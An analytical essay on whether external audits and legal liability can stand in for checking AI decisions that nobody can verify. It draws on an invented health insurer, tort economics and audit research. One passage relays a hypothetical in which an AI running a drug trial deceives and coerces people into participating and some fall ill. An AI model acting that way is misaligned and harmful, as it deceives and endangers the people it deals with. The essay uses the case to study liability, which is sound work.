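# External audit and liability as substitutes for checking AI outputs

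## When no one inside can check an AI's decision

Organisations use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit or whether an insurer pays for a treatment. Often nobody in the organisation can tell, before acting, whether a particular decision is right. Regulators and legal scholars have proposed two arrangements that work from outside the organisation. Under liability, someone must pay when a decision causes harm. In an external audit, an independent party examines the AI system and the organisation behind it. The main attraction of both is that nobody has to decide each case a second time.

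Suppose a health insurer receives 100,000 claims a year and uses an AI system, bought from another company, to decide whether to pay or refuse each one. This insurer is invented, but PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) describes health insurers using AI to help determine which treatments they approve in advance. If a trained reviewer needs half an hour to decide a claim again carefully, redoing all 100,000 would take 50,000 hours, or about thirty people working full time, and the insurer would have saved little by buying the system. So it lets most decisions through unread. Each of those is an unverifiable output, meaning a decision that the organisation relying on it cannot confirm as correct at acceptable cost before acting on it.

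### Why checking fails

Cost is the most familiar obstacle. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six document tasks from financial services on four models and calculated what share of the output a person must inspect to keep the remaining errors within 1%. When a tool gave no indication of its confidence, the reviewer had no basis for skipping anything, so the share was 100%. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence reduced the share to 49%, and the errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. At that rate our insurer would still have 49,000 claims to read. Ahuja concludes that an AI tool is worth using even under full review when checking costs much less than producing the answer, as when someone looks up a fee in a fund document, but not when checking costs nearly as much as deciding.

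The insurer could read a sample instead. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, regard this as inevitable because the volume of AI output grows faster than the supply of expert reviewers. Sampling works well for common errors. If the system gets 2% of claims wrong, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten mistakes. If it gets one in a thousand wrong, it still makes 100 bad decisions a year, but there is about a 61% chance that a sample of 500 contains none of them. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) likewise reports, from experiments on sets of statements with known answers, that a partial check is least informative when the material is mostly right but contains a few errors. Those experiments assumed a checker who makes no mistakes. Human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, which is why *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the cost of checking can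 rise as a system becomes more accurate.

In other cases the checker lacks the expertise. A claims clerk can confirm that a policy was in force on the day of treatment but cannot judge whether a stroke patient needs three more weeks in a rehabilitation facility. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, treat this lack of expertise as a cost, and to some extent it is, because the insurer can hire a physician. But physicians with the right experience are scarce, and an unqualified reviewer's signature adds little. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, warns that caseworkers may approve an AI recommendation without reasoning through the case, a tendency known as automation bias. Caputo considers it evidence that there is no meaningful human oversight when an official never overrides the system.

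A second AI system is cheap and may know more medicine than the clerk, but the evidence so far on whether it can solve both problems is discouraging. In Ahuja's small study, when the tool checked its own answers against the source, the share left for human review fell only a little further, to 44%, and the work took 2.3 times as long as with the plain tool. Errors stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 set-ups. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) also points out that any model checking itself cannot detect the errors it makes consistently. Catalini and colleagues add that a separate checker will make the same mistakes as the first system if the two share the same weaknesses.

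For other decisions, no one ever learns the right answer. The insurer refuses the three weeks of rehabilitation, and the patient goes home and recovers slowly. No one can observe whether she would have recovered faster in the facility, and physicians may disagree about whether she needed the longer stay. Spending more and hiring better experts will produce more opinions on her case but won't settle it.

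Catalini and colleagues offer a formula that helps to show why this obstacle differs from the other two:

cost of checking = expert's pay × time until the truth appears ÷ expert's experience

In the formula, the cost of checking rises with time because whoever approves a decision remains answerable for it until the outcome is known. The formula divides by experience because a seasoned expert can often foresee an outcome without waiting for it. A firm checks a task only if the cost is below its checking budget, B. Liability raises B in this model because a firm that expects to pay for failures will spend more to find them. A larger budget helps when the obstacle is high pay or scarce experience. But if the outcome never becomes known, the time in the formula has no limit, and no budget is large enough. The formula is highly simplified, but I expect this would also be true of a more realistic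 one.

Liability and audits are hardest to use when no one can tell what the right decision was. Liability depends on someone recognising a harm, and a patient who doesn't know she would have recovered faster has no reason to sue. An auditor has to compare the system's decisions with correct ones to find errors. Ahuja's study had this problem because one entry in its answer key was wrong. The entry put a client above certain legal thresholds when the client's figures fell below all of them. Two models lost marks for being right, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. The error passed every verification step in the study, and Ahuja found it only because the result looked implausible.

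An organisation can sometimes pay to test its AI's decisions. The insurer could fund a random selection of the rehabilitation stays its system would refuse, then compare those patients' recoveries with those of patients who were refused. This would show whether the refused care helps patients on average, but not whether the system wronged a particular patient, which she would need to establish in an individual lawsuit.

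### The parties and the terms

The developer is the company that builds or trains the AI system (the "provider" in EU law). The operator is the company that uses the system to make decisions affecting others, in this case the insurer (the "deployer" in EU law). Either may have to pay for a harmful decision, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists cloud hosts and individual users as other candidates.

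Under negligence, a party pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. If the insurer tested its system thoroughly and the system still refused a valid claim, the patient would probably lose under negligence and win under strict liability. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely, under current law, to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry has few settled norms for careful practice.

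Audits could help to supply those norms. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. They suggest that an audit can document reasonable care before anything goes wrong. An audit is external when the auditor is independent of the organisation. An evaluation is narrower. It tests what a model does on chosen tasks, such as assessing 1,000 old insurance claims with known outcomes. An evaluation may form part of an audit, but an auditor would also want to know who chose the claims and what the insurer did about the results.

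### From a decision to better behaviour

Outside pressure improves decisions only if each step in a sequence occurs. A decision causes harm, someone discovers the harm, someone attributes it to the decision and to a responsible party, that party suffers a consequence, and the consequence leads it to behave better. The *AI Accountability Policy Report* from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes a related sequence, in which documentation and access support independent evaluations, which then feed into liability and regulation. NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) adds that disclosure alone does not make a company accountable, because somebody has to act on what the company discloses.

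Lawsuits against US health insurers show how liability can fail, first because harm may go undiscovered. Patients suing UnitedHealth allege that the company counted on sick people lacking the knowledge and resources to appeal, according to Becker's ASC's *Lawsuit alleges UnitedHealth used AI to wrongfully deny claims*. If they are right, most of the harm would never have reached a court.

Even patients who sued have had difficulty showing that an algorithm decided their cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that some insurers denied using an algorithm on the plaintiffs' claims, and that proving otherwise can be hard. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a federal court in California dismissed claims by some insured members because the insurer had not used the challenged algorithm to decide their cases, but let other allegations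 go ahead. The algorithm's role is less clear in the UnitedHealth dispute. The company describes its tool, nH Predict, as merely "a guide", but InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which claimed that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. If that is accurate, a human signature on a refusal reveals very little about whether a person or the algorithm made the decision.

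Attributing fault does not always require looking inside the system. Anat Lior, another law professor, gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court may infer fault from the circumstances alone. The court can do so because everyone can see that the car should have stopped, but there is no such obvious sign of fault when a rehabilitation stay is refused.

Any consequences come late. Members sued the insurer Cigna over its claims algorithm in July 2023, and Georgetown Law's *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corporation et al* records an order of dismissal in August 2026, a day after a joint filing by the parties. Hilton (2026), in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, reported that the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case, also from 2023, were still waiting for tens of thousands of documents in April 2026, when the judge gave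 the company until the end of the month to hand them over. An operator can replace its AI system several times in three years, so consequences this slow improve behaviour mainly if firms anticipate them.

### Output, system and organisation

Checking need not mean checking the individual decision. An examiner can look at any of three things, and each leaves something out.

| What the examiner checks | What this involves at the insurer | What it can miss |
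|---|---|---|
| An output | Reading one claim file and deciding it again | Errors in all the files nobody reads |
| The system that produces outputs | Running the system on past claims with known outcomes | Later changes to the system, and claims with no known right answer |
| The organisation that runs the system | Examining who approved the system, how staff use it and what happens to complaints | Wrong decisions that come out of sound procedures |

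The distinction between system and organisation follows *Auditing large language models* (2023), which separates audits of a company's governance from audits of a model and of the applications built on it. Findings at each level inform audits at the others. For example, a model audit might show that the system is unreliable on rare diseases, and auditors of the application would then check whether the insurer sends those claims to a physician.

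A single examination of the system bears on thousands of decisions, but its result goes out of date. *The Verification Tax* (2026) estimates how long a result stays valid by dividing the error an examiner will tolerate by the rate at which the system drifts. With a tolerance of two percentage points and a drift of half a point a month, a result would last four months. The paper also finds that even where known answers exist, there can be too few of them to test against. In one illustrative case, testing a medical-imaging system across ten demographic groups would take 1.25 million labelled examples, but only roughly 700,000 are available.

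The reason to examine the organisation as well is that a good system can do harm if people misuse it. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk emerges from the interaction of software, hardware and governance, so testing one component in isolation can lead to the wrong conclusion. The alleged 1% goal at UnitedHealth is an example. A test of nH Predict's forecasts might have found them accurate on average, but it would not have revealed whether managers were pressing staff to treat an average as a limit for each patient.

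Caputo takes the idea of substitution furthest, in a proposal for US government agencies that use AI to decide matters such as benefit claims. Under "deference to audit", a court would ask whether the agency had documented, tested and monitored its system and obtained independent verification that it met the auditing standards. If so, the court would presume the technical side of the decision to be reasonable, without trying to determine whether the AI-assisted reasoning was correct. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed.

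The same bargain could be offered to the insurer. Whether it should be depends on when checks on the system and the organisation, backed by liability, can replace checks on the individual decision, which Caputo's proposal leaves partly open. An auditor can count mistakes in claims refused because of a lapsed policy, since patients can produce their payment records. For the refused rehabilitation stay, someone would first have to find a way to tell that a mistake had occurred.

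## How liability rewards care without checking each decision

A court that compensates a patient for a wrongly refused insurance claim corrects one decision, usually years late. Legal economists are more interested in how liability affects the insurer's earlier decision about how much to spend on avoiding mistakes. An insurer that expects to pay for wrongful refusals has a reason to make fewer of them, even if nobody rechecks most of its decisions.

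### When a precaution is worth its cost

A firm that cares only about money will take a precaution when

cost of the precaution < enforcement probability × harm the precaution prevents

The enforcement probability is the chance that someone notices a harm, traces it to its cause and obtains payment. The formula assumes that damages equal the harm.

Suppose our insurer wrongly refuses 1% of its 100,000 claims a year, and each mistake costs the patient $8,000. The harm comes to $8m a year. For an extra $2m a year, the developer offers an improved system that would halve the errors, preventing $4m of harm, which is more than the improvement costs. If every wronged patient recovered her loss from the insurer, the insurer would save $4m by spending $2m, and it would buy the improvement. But if only 5% of them recover their losses, the insurer pays $400,000 a year without the improvement and $200,000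 with it, so it won't spend $2m on the improvement.

The insurer breaks even at an enforcement probability of 50%, which is the $2m cost divided by the $4m of harm prevented. Liability still has some effect below that point. At 5%, the insurer will take any precaution that prevents more than $20 of harm for each dollar it costs. That might include fixing an obvious software bug, but not buying a better system.

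*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) states the argument in general form. A firm spends x on care, has an accident with probability a(x), and causes harm h if the accident happens. The best level of care minimises x + a(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A firm that always pays for the harm it causes bears this total itself, so it chooses the best level out of self-interest. If liability is enforced only with probability p, below 1, the firm minimises x + p·a(x)h instead and spends too little on care.

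When enforcement works, nobody outside the firm has to know which precautions exist or what they cost, and the firm needs to know only averages. Our insurer could have experts re-decide a random sample of 5,000 claims, which would take 2,500 hours instead of 50,000 and find about fifty wrongful refusals. The insurer could then estimate its yearly liability bill and judge whether the improvement was worth buying. Courts would examine only the claims that patients chose to contest.

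Many patients with good cases won't pursue them because, as Shavell notes, victims sue only if they expect to recover more than they would spend on legal costs. A patient who would have to pay a lawyer $10,000 to win back $8,000 will drop the matter, unless she can share the cost with others in a joint lawsuit. Enforcement therefore tends to be unlikely when harm is large in total but small for each victim.

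Courts could compensate for the missing lawsuits by multiplying damages by 1/p, which is 20 when p is 5%. Each patient who won would then receive $160,000 for an $8,000 loss. The insurer would expect to pay $8m a year without the improvement and $4m with it, so it would buy the improvement. But the court has to know p, which depends on how many victims never came forward. If p were actually 10%, a multiplier of 20 would charge the insurer twice the harm it caused. More patients would also sue if they could win $160,000, which would raise p and make the multiplier too high.

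### What a court has to find out

In the example so far, the insurer pays for every wrongful refusal that a patient proves, as it would under strict liability. Shavell shows that a negligence rule leads to the same optimal level of care if victims always recover the damages they are owed and courts set the standard of due care correctly.

When victims do not always recover, negligence can provide the stronger incentive, because a firm that meets the standard owes nothing at all. Suppose a court regards the $2m improvement as due care, and would hold an insurer without it liable for all its wrongful refusals. Buying the improvement then frees the insurer from liability for the full $8m of harm, not just the $4m that the improvement prevents. The break-even probability falls from 50% to 25%. (If the court charged a careless insurer only for the refusals that the improvement would have prevented,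 the figure would go back to 50%.)

This stronger incentive requires the court to know much more. Shavell points out that under strict liability the court needs to observe only the harm, while under negligence it must also work out the best level of care and how much care the firm took. In the insurer's case, a judge would have to decide whether the improved system was available, how many errors it would have prevented and whether $2m was a reasonable price. The court still faces a checking problem, but about the system instead of the claim, and the judge probably knows less about the system than the insurer does.

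A court also can't enforce a standard for conduct it can't see. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. The insurer's equivalent might be how attentively staff read the system's recommendations before approving them. Strict liability still rewards this kind of care, because the insurer pays for wrongful refusals and inattentive staff let more of them through.

Courts also make mistakes about care. Shavell finds that if those mistakes are fairly small, firms tend to take more care than is ideal, because a little extra care lowers their risk of being wrongly found negligent. With AI, the mistakes may not be small. Without settled norms, a firm can't guess where the standard lies, so it doesn't know how much extra care to take.

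Negligence can also lead a firm to use the system when it would be better not to. Suppose the thirty reviewers who could replace the system cost $3m a year and would make almost no wrongful refusals. Even if the basic system is free, the improvement costs $2m and the improved system still causes $4m of harm, for a total of $6m. Society would be better off with the reviewers. But under negligence, an insurer that has bought the improvement owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it compares $2m with $3m and keeps the system. Under strict liability with full enforcement, it would have to pay the full $6m and would rehire the reviewers instead.

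All of this favours strict liability for decisions that are hard to check, but it does not solve the problem. The patient denied three more weeks of rehabilitation no longer has to prove that the insurer was careless, but she still has to prove that she needed the stay and that the refusal harmed her. If she sues the developer under product liability law, she generally also has to show that the system was defective. Legal presumptions and duties to disclose records may make these things easier to prove. Where they don't, the probability of enforcement stays close to zero under both negligence and strict liability, and no realistic multiplier will make up for it.

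### Liability or regulation

A regulator could order the insurer to buy the improvement. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

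Liability has an advantage when the firm knows more than the regulator, because under liability the firm chooses the precautions. Our insurer knows its claims, staff and software better than a regulator would. It could also easily pay $8m. Liability also costs less to run, since a regulator has to inspect firms whether or not they have done harm. Shavell (2012) later argued that negligence has a built-in cost advantage for this reason, and that courts can afford to examine conduct in more detail because they do so only after harm occurs.

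The chance of escaping a lawsuit favors regulation over liability, and at an enforcement probability of 5% it probably outweighs the other factors. An insurer's superior knowledge does little for patients if the insurer has no reason to act on it. Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident between private parties, while activities that endanger health or the environment often need direct regulation. Wrongful refusals by an algorithm resemble pollution in that a firm may harm many people who never learn of it.

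In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. In his model, regulation falls short because the regulator lacks knowledge, and liability falls short because firms may escape suit or be unable to pay. For example, a regulator might require every insurer to test its system on a sample of past claims, and leave liability to reward precautions that the regulator hadn't thought of.

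### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

A firm can't pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. To that person, an accident costing $100,000 is no worse than one costing $30,000. Economists call such a party judgment-proof, even if it could pay part of the damages.

If an AI developer worth $1bn has a system with a 1% chance of causing $10bn of harm, the expected harm is $100m, and society should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the risk. But the developer can't lose more than the $1bn it is worth, so its expected loss is $10m, and it will spend no more than that. Its incentive is a tenth of what it should be, even though it is certain to be held liable if the harm occurs. The weak incentive also affects whether it builds the system at all. Shavell describes an electric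 utility with $100m in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, only because its own loss can't exceed $100m.

The problem is milder under negligence. Suppose the developer could halve the 1% risk by spending $8m. Under strict liability, the precaution would cut its expected loss from $10m to $5m, so it would refuse. Under negligence, if a court would treat the precaution as due care, taking it would free the developer from liability and save the full $10m, so it would accept. Shavell proves more generally that firms start taking proper care under negligence at a level of assets that is below the harm they might cause and at which they would still take too little care under strict liability. This gives legislators a reason to prefer negligence if they worry about judgment-proof AI companies, though concern about what courts can observe is a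 reason to prefer strict liability.

Multiplying damages doesn't help when a firm can't pay the award. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who can't pay from injurers whom nobody brings to court. Higher damages can correct for injurers who are never sued, because the defendants who do appear in court pay more, but a firm that already stands to lose all its assets has nothing more to pay with.

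Shavell reviews several remedies, each with a drawback. A legislator could require a minimum level of assets, but this would exclude some firms that should operate. In his example, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but so rarely that the expected loss is only $100,000. A $2m asset requirement would exclude an owner able and willing to pay that $100,000. Courts could make a parent company or another related party pay, which reduces risk if that party has money and some control over the firm. Criminal penalties can deter people who have few assets to lose, but they are expensive to impose. Safety regulation acts directly on precautions, but its quality depends on what the regulator knows, and a firm that complies still doesn't pay for the harm that remains. Compulsory insurance makes the firm pay for expected harm through its premiums, but it can weaken the incentive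 to take care if the insurer can't observe how careful the firm is.

### Paying in advance for a catastrophe

The most extreme case is a harm too large for anyone to pay for, or one that would leave no one to collect. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that most of the expected harm from AI is of this kind. In an essay for Noema, he gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the outcome could be.

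Weil proposes two changes to US law. The first is strict liability for frontier AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing these systems to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities so dangerous that people who do them must pay for the injuries they cause, even if they took reasonable precautions. The second, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is a new form of punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's own loss. Because no court can collect damages after a catastrophe, courts would award them earlier, in cases where a similar failure caused less harm.

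Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. Unable to recruit enough participants honestly, it deceives and coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. The company had presumably believed that the system was safe, and was lucky to learn otherwise from a case in which no one died. If training and deploying the system had created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil would have the company pay a millionth of the cost of human extinction, divided among the injured participants.

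In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm for which no one could ever collect damages in court. CP is the plaintiff's loss, and CT is the total loss for which people can collect damages. EP measures how closely her kind of injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1, and if they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure over all the injuries.

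Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of eight billion lives is valued at $10m. Human extinction would then be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80bn. If the trial participants lost $20m in total, and one participant lost $1m from an injury with an average connection to the catastrophic risk, she would receive a twentieth of the $80bn, or $4bn. If the connection were a fifth as strong, she would receive $800m.

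One objection is that companies would work to eliminate the small, embarrassing failures and leave the catastrophic risk alone. Weil accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that this could happen, and so wants the formula to give heavy weight to the connection between the two. The formula also keeps total punitive damages the same if a company halves the injuries without reducing N, because each remaining plaintiff's share doubles. The company can reduce the total only by reducing the catastrophic risk or by preventing every smaller injury. A company that suppressed all visible failures would therefore pay none, even if the catastrophic risk remained.

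Estimating N is harder to defend. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate how likely it is to be capable of each and how likely it would be to do it. The total is a minimum, since the evaluators may have overlooked some dangers. They would have to rely on what the company knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system, and could not use the later injury as evidence. Weil concedes there may be no single correct value, but thinks juries could choose a figure within the range of reasonable estimates.

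That range could be very wide. If experts put the risk of extinction anywhere between one in ten million and one in 100,000, the damages in the example would run from $8bn to $800bn. There is no record of past extinctions to compare the estimates with, so the jury would face the checking problem in its most severe form. Even $8bn would give a company a stronger reason for caution than it has now, but, as with ordinary damages, a company could not pay more than its total assets. The scheme therefore works best when the catastrophic risk is small enough that the company could afford the damages. Weil's more recent proposals partly address this. A Harvard College (2026) listing for a talk he gave in February describes a framework that also includes insurance requirements, which increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

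Some catastrophes might come without any smaller failure beforehand, so there would be no earlier case in which to award the damages. Weil acknowledges this limit in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. He adds that liability can't deal well with competition between companies. A company that advances the frontier may lead its rivals to hurry and take less care, but he considers it neither appropriate nor feasible to make the first company pay for what the others then do.

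Critics also disagree about how much weight liability should carry. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI. He says current US law is far from what he wants because it requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. He calls his proposals controversial, though he says in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that most objections come from people who doubt either the catastrophic risk or the political prospects.

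### An experiment with services that buyers cannot judge

Most of the theory above concerns accidents between strangers, but the insurer's patients are also its customers, and in principle customers can punish a careless firm by leaving. According to Shavell's survey, firms take proper care even without liability if buyers can see how risky each firm's product is. But if buyers know only the average risk across all firms, no firm can charge more for being careful, so no firm will be careful without liability.

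Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer can't judge, even afterwards, whether she received what she needed. Car repairs and medical treatment are standard examples. In *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested two remedies in a laboratory market. Under what they called liability, the seller had to provide a service good enough to solve the buyer's problem. Under verifiability, the buyer still didn't know which service she had needed, but she could see which one she had received, so the seller couldn't provide the cheap one and charge for the expensive one.

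Each buyer in the market had an equal chance of needing a cheap treatment, which cost the seller 2 points, or an expensive one, which cost 6. Only the seller knew which one the buyer needed. A sufficient treatment was worth 10 points to the buyer and an insufficient one was worth nothing. Anyone who stayed out of the market received 1.6 points.

Standard theory predicts that this market collapses without either remedy. A selfish seller always provides the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. The buyer then has a 50% chance of getting a useless treatment, so the purchase is worth 5 points to her on average, and she will pay at most 3 because prices are whole numbers. The seller would earn 1 point at that price, less than the 1.6 for staying out.

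Either liability or verifiability should be enough to solve the problem. Under liability, the seller can't provide too little, and buyers will pay up to 8. Under verifiability, the seller can set prices of 6 and 10, which earn a 4-point profit on either treatment. Buyers can see that the seller then gains nothing by choosing the wrong treatment, so they should trust the choice.

The participants, 936 undergraduates, played as buyers or sellers for 16 rounds. Dulleck and colleagues switched liability and verifiability on and off. They also varied whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds (reputation) and whether they could choose among four sellers (competition), which made 16 versions of the market. Efficiency in the table is the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

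| Rule in force | Buyers who traded | Buyers needing the expensive treatment who got the cheap one | Efficiency | Efficiency with reputation and competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 53% | 18% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% | 46% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible by design | 84% | 96% |
| Both | 82% | Impossible by design | 81% | 93% |

The first three columns of figures come from markets without reputation or competition, where liability raised efficiency from 18% to 84% and verifiability had no significant effect. Sellers would have been trustworthy under verifiability if their prices had given them equal profits on the two treatments, but only about 4% of their price pairs did, and about 95% made the cheap treatment more profitable. Even at equal-profit prices, sellers often provided the expensive treatment to buyers who didn't need it. Dulleck and colleagues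 attribute this partly to sellers who were willing to waste money to avoid earning less than the buyer.

Even with neither remedy in force, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in every round. Under liability but without verifiability, sellers who provided the cheap treatment still charged for the expensive one in 75% of the cases where they could. Buyers also paid more on average under liability, but they ended up better off because the treatment always worked.

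The result matters for audits because some provide little more than verifiability. An auditor might confirm that the insurer ran the system it claimed to run and that a physician opened each file. The patient would know what service she had received, but not whether the refusal was right. An audit that measured how often the system's decisions were wrong would go further, but the experiment didn't test anything like it.

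Liability in the laboratory was also much stronger than in real markets. The software prevented sellers from providing too little, so no buyer had to notice the harm, find a lawyer or prove her case, and no seller could run out of money. If a cheating seller instead faced only some chance of having to pay the buyer's 10-point loss, a selfish seller, who saves 4 points by cheating, would provide proper treatment only if that chance were above 40%. At our insurer's 5%, the expected penalty would be half a point. The 84% is therefore best read as the effect of perfect enforcement. Dulleck and colleagues warn that strict liability is difficult to impose in real markets, because courts often can't measure whether a treatment worked (pain, for example, is difficult to prove) and because the outcome may depend on the patient's own behaviour.

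Sellers in the experiment had another advantage over an AI operator because they always knew what the buyer needed, so they could comply with liability just by choosing to be honest. The insurer and the developer may not know whether the patient needs three more weeks of rehabilitation. Dulleck and colleagues point out that sellers who are unsure and can be sued for doing too little have a reason to do too much. An insurer facing heavy liability for wrongful refusals might improve its system, but it might also approve nearly every doubtful stay and raise everyone's premiums.

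## Who pays when a decision has been delegated to AI

So far our insurer has paid for its own wrongful refusals. But it bought its system from a developer, and a patient might want to sue either company. The choice matters because the developer can make the system more accurate, while the insurer can check what the system recommends or stop using it.

### A model of an expert and an AI system

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, compare the two with a mathematical model. An expert, such as a physician, chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as surgery. The safe option earns her nothing and harms nobody. The risky option earns her V, but if conditions turn out to be bad, which happens with probability q, it causes someone else a harm H that is larger than V. She then also suffers a loss d, which covers the damage to her reputation and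 her concern for the patient, no matter who is liable for H.

Before deciding, she can buy a recommendation from an AI system. With probability ρ, which the model calls the system's accuracy, the recommendation rests on sound information and is right. Otherwise the system hallucinates, and its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. A system with an accuracy of 0.8 is therefore right 90% of the time, because half of its hallucinations are correct by luck. After a favourable recommendation, the chance that conditions are bad is

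q(1 − ρ) ÷ [q(1 − ρ) + (1 − q)(1 + ρ)]

If q is 30% and the accuracy is 0.8, this comes to 0.06 ÷ 1.32, or about 4.5%. The recommendation removes most of the risk, but about one operation in 22 will still do harm.

The expert can reduce the risk further by checking the recommendation, at a cost of k. A check exposes a hallucination with probability m and never raises a false alarm. In an earlier version of the paper, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) give the example of an engineer who notices that an AI-designed bridge is too low for ships to pass under. If m is 0.8 and the physician's check finds nothing wrong, the chance of harm falls from 4.5% to about 1%. If she finds a hallucination, she ignores the recommendation and the chance of harm returns to 30%.

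Before any of this, the developer can spend money to raise the AI's accuracy above a publicly known baseline, but buyers can't see whether it has. If the expert is liable, the developer has no reason to spend anything, since it can't charge more for an improvement buyers can't see. If the developer is liable, it will invest to reduce its own damages, but the expert has less reason to check the AI's output.

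### Which of them should be liable

In one illustration, De Chiara and colleagues set V at 4, H at 20, d at 4, q at 30%, k at 0.2 and m at 0.8. Suppose the accuracy is 0.8 and the system recommends surgery. If the expert is liable, she expects to gain 2.91 by operating without a check and 3.10 by checking first, so she checks. If the developer is liable, the figures are 3.82 and 3.28, so she operates without checking.

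The table applies their formulas to three levels of baseline accuracy. Surplus is the combined profit of the expert and the developer after one of them has paid for any harm, so it also measures the benefit to society.

| Baseline accuracy | Surplus, expert liable | Cases ending in harm, expert liable | Surplus, developer liable | Cases ending in harm, developer liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 (she checks) | 1.5% | 0.99 | 5.5% |
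| 0.8 | 2.04 (she checks) | 0.6% | 2.19 | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | 2.36 (she doesn't check) | 1.5% | 2.60 | 0.3% |

At a baseline of 0.5, hallucinations are common and the expert's checks catch most of them, so expert liability is better. Developer liability becomes better at a baseline of about 0.65. At 0.8 it still leads to more harm than expert liability, but checking has downsides too. For example, the expert abandons some operations that would have succeeded because she finds a hallucination. At 0.9 she wouldn't check under either rule, so the choice of rule only affects whether the developer has a reason to improve the system.

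De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that operator liability can be the better rule only if it induces checking, and that developer liability is always better once the baseline technology is accurate enough. Developer liability is also better whenever the activity is already fairly safe (q below one in six in this example), because the expert then follows favourable recommendations unchecked under either rule.

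The first result applies directly to unverifiable outputs. With the numbers above, checking is never worthwhile if it costs more than about 1.4, or a little over a third of what the expert earns from the operation. A reviewer at our insurer might notice that the system had read the wrong patient's scan. But if she cannot affordably tell whether a recommendation is sound, there is no reason in the model to make the insurer liable instead of the developer.

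Better technology can also make things worse by ending checks that are still needed. Suppose the developer is liable and the expert has more at stake personally (d is 16 instead of 4). At a baseline of 0.58, she checks to protect her reputation, and 1.2% of cases end in harm. At a baseline of 0.60, the system is just good enough that she stops checking. The developer responds by investing more, which raises accuracy to 0.72, but harm rises to 4.2% of cases and the surplus falls from 1.29 to 0.87. Better human checking can also backfire. If the developer expects the expert to catch 80% of hallucinations, each improvement in accuracy saves the developer only a fifth as much in damages, so it invests less.

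The two rules conflict because the investment is hidden. If buyers could see the system's true accuracy, they would pay more for a better system. De Chiara and colleagues show that making the expert liable would then produce the best outcome on both sides. An audit that credibly measured and published accuracy could therefore partly substitute for developer liability.

In the model, every harm leads to full payment, and the results are sensitive to this assumption. At an accuracy of 0.8, a liable expert checks only if her chance of having to pay for a harm is above about 74%. At the 5% enforcement probability in the earlier insurance example, she would behave almost as if she were not liable. Two other assumptions are that both parties can afford the damages and that there is only one developer.

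### Escaping liability by checking

Under what De Chiara and colleagues call conditional liability, the expert is liable if she did not check, and the developer is liable if she did. A legislator might hope that this rule would encourage both checking and investment. It gives the expert a strong reason to check. At an accuracy of 0.8, a check costing 0.2 frees her from expected damages of about 0.9.

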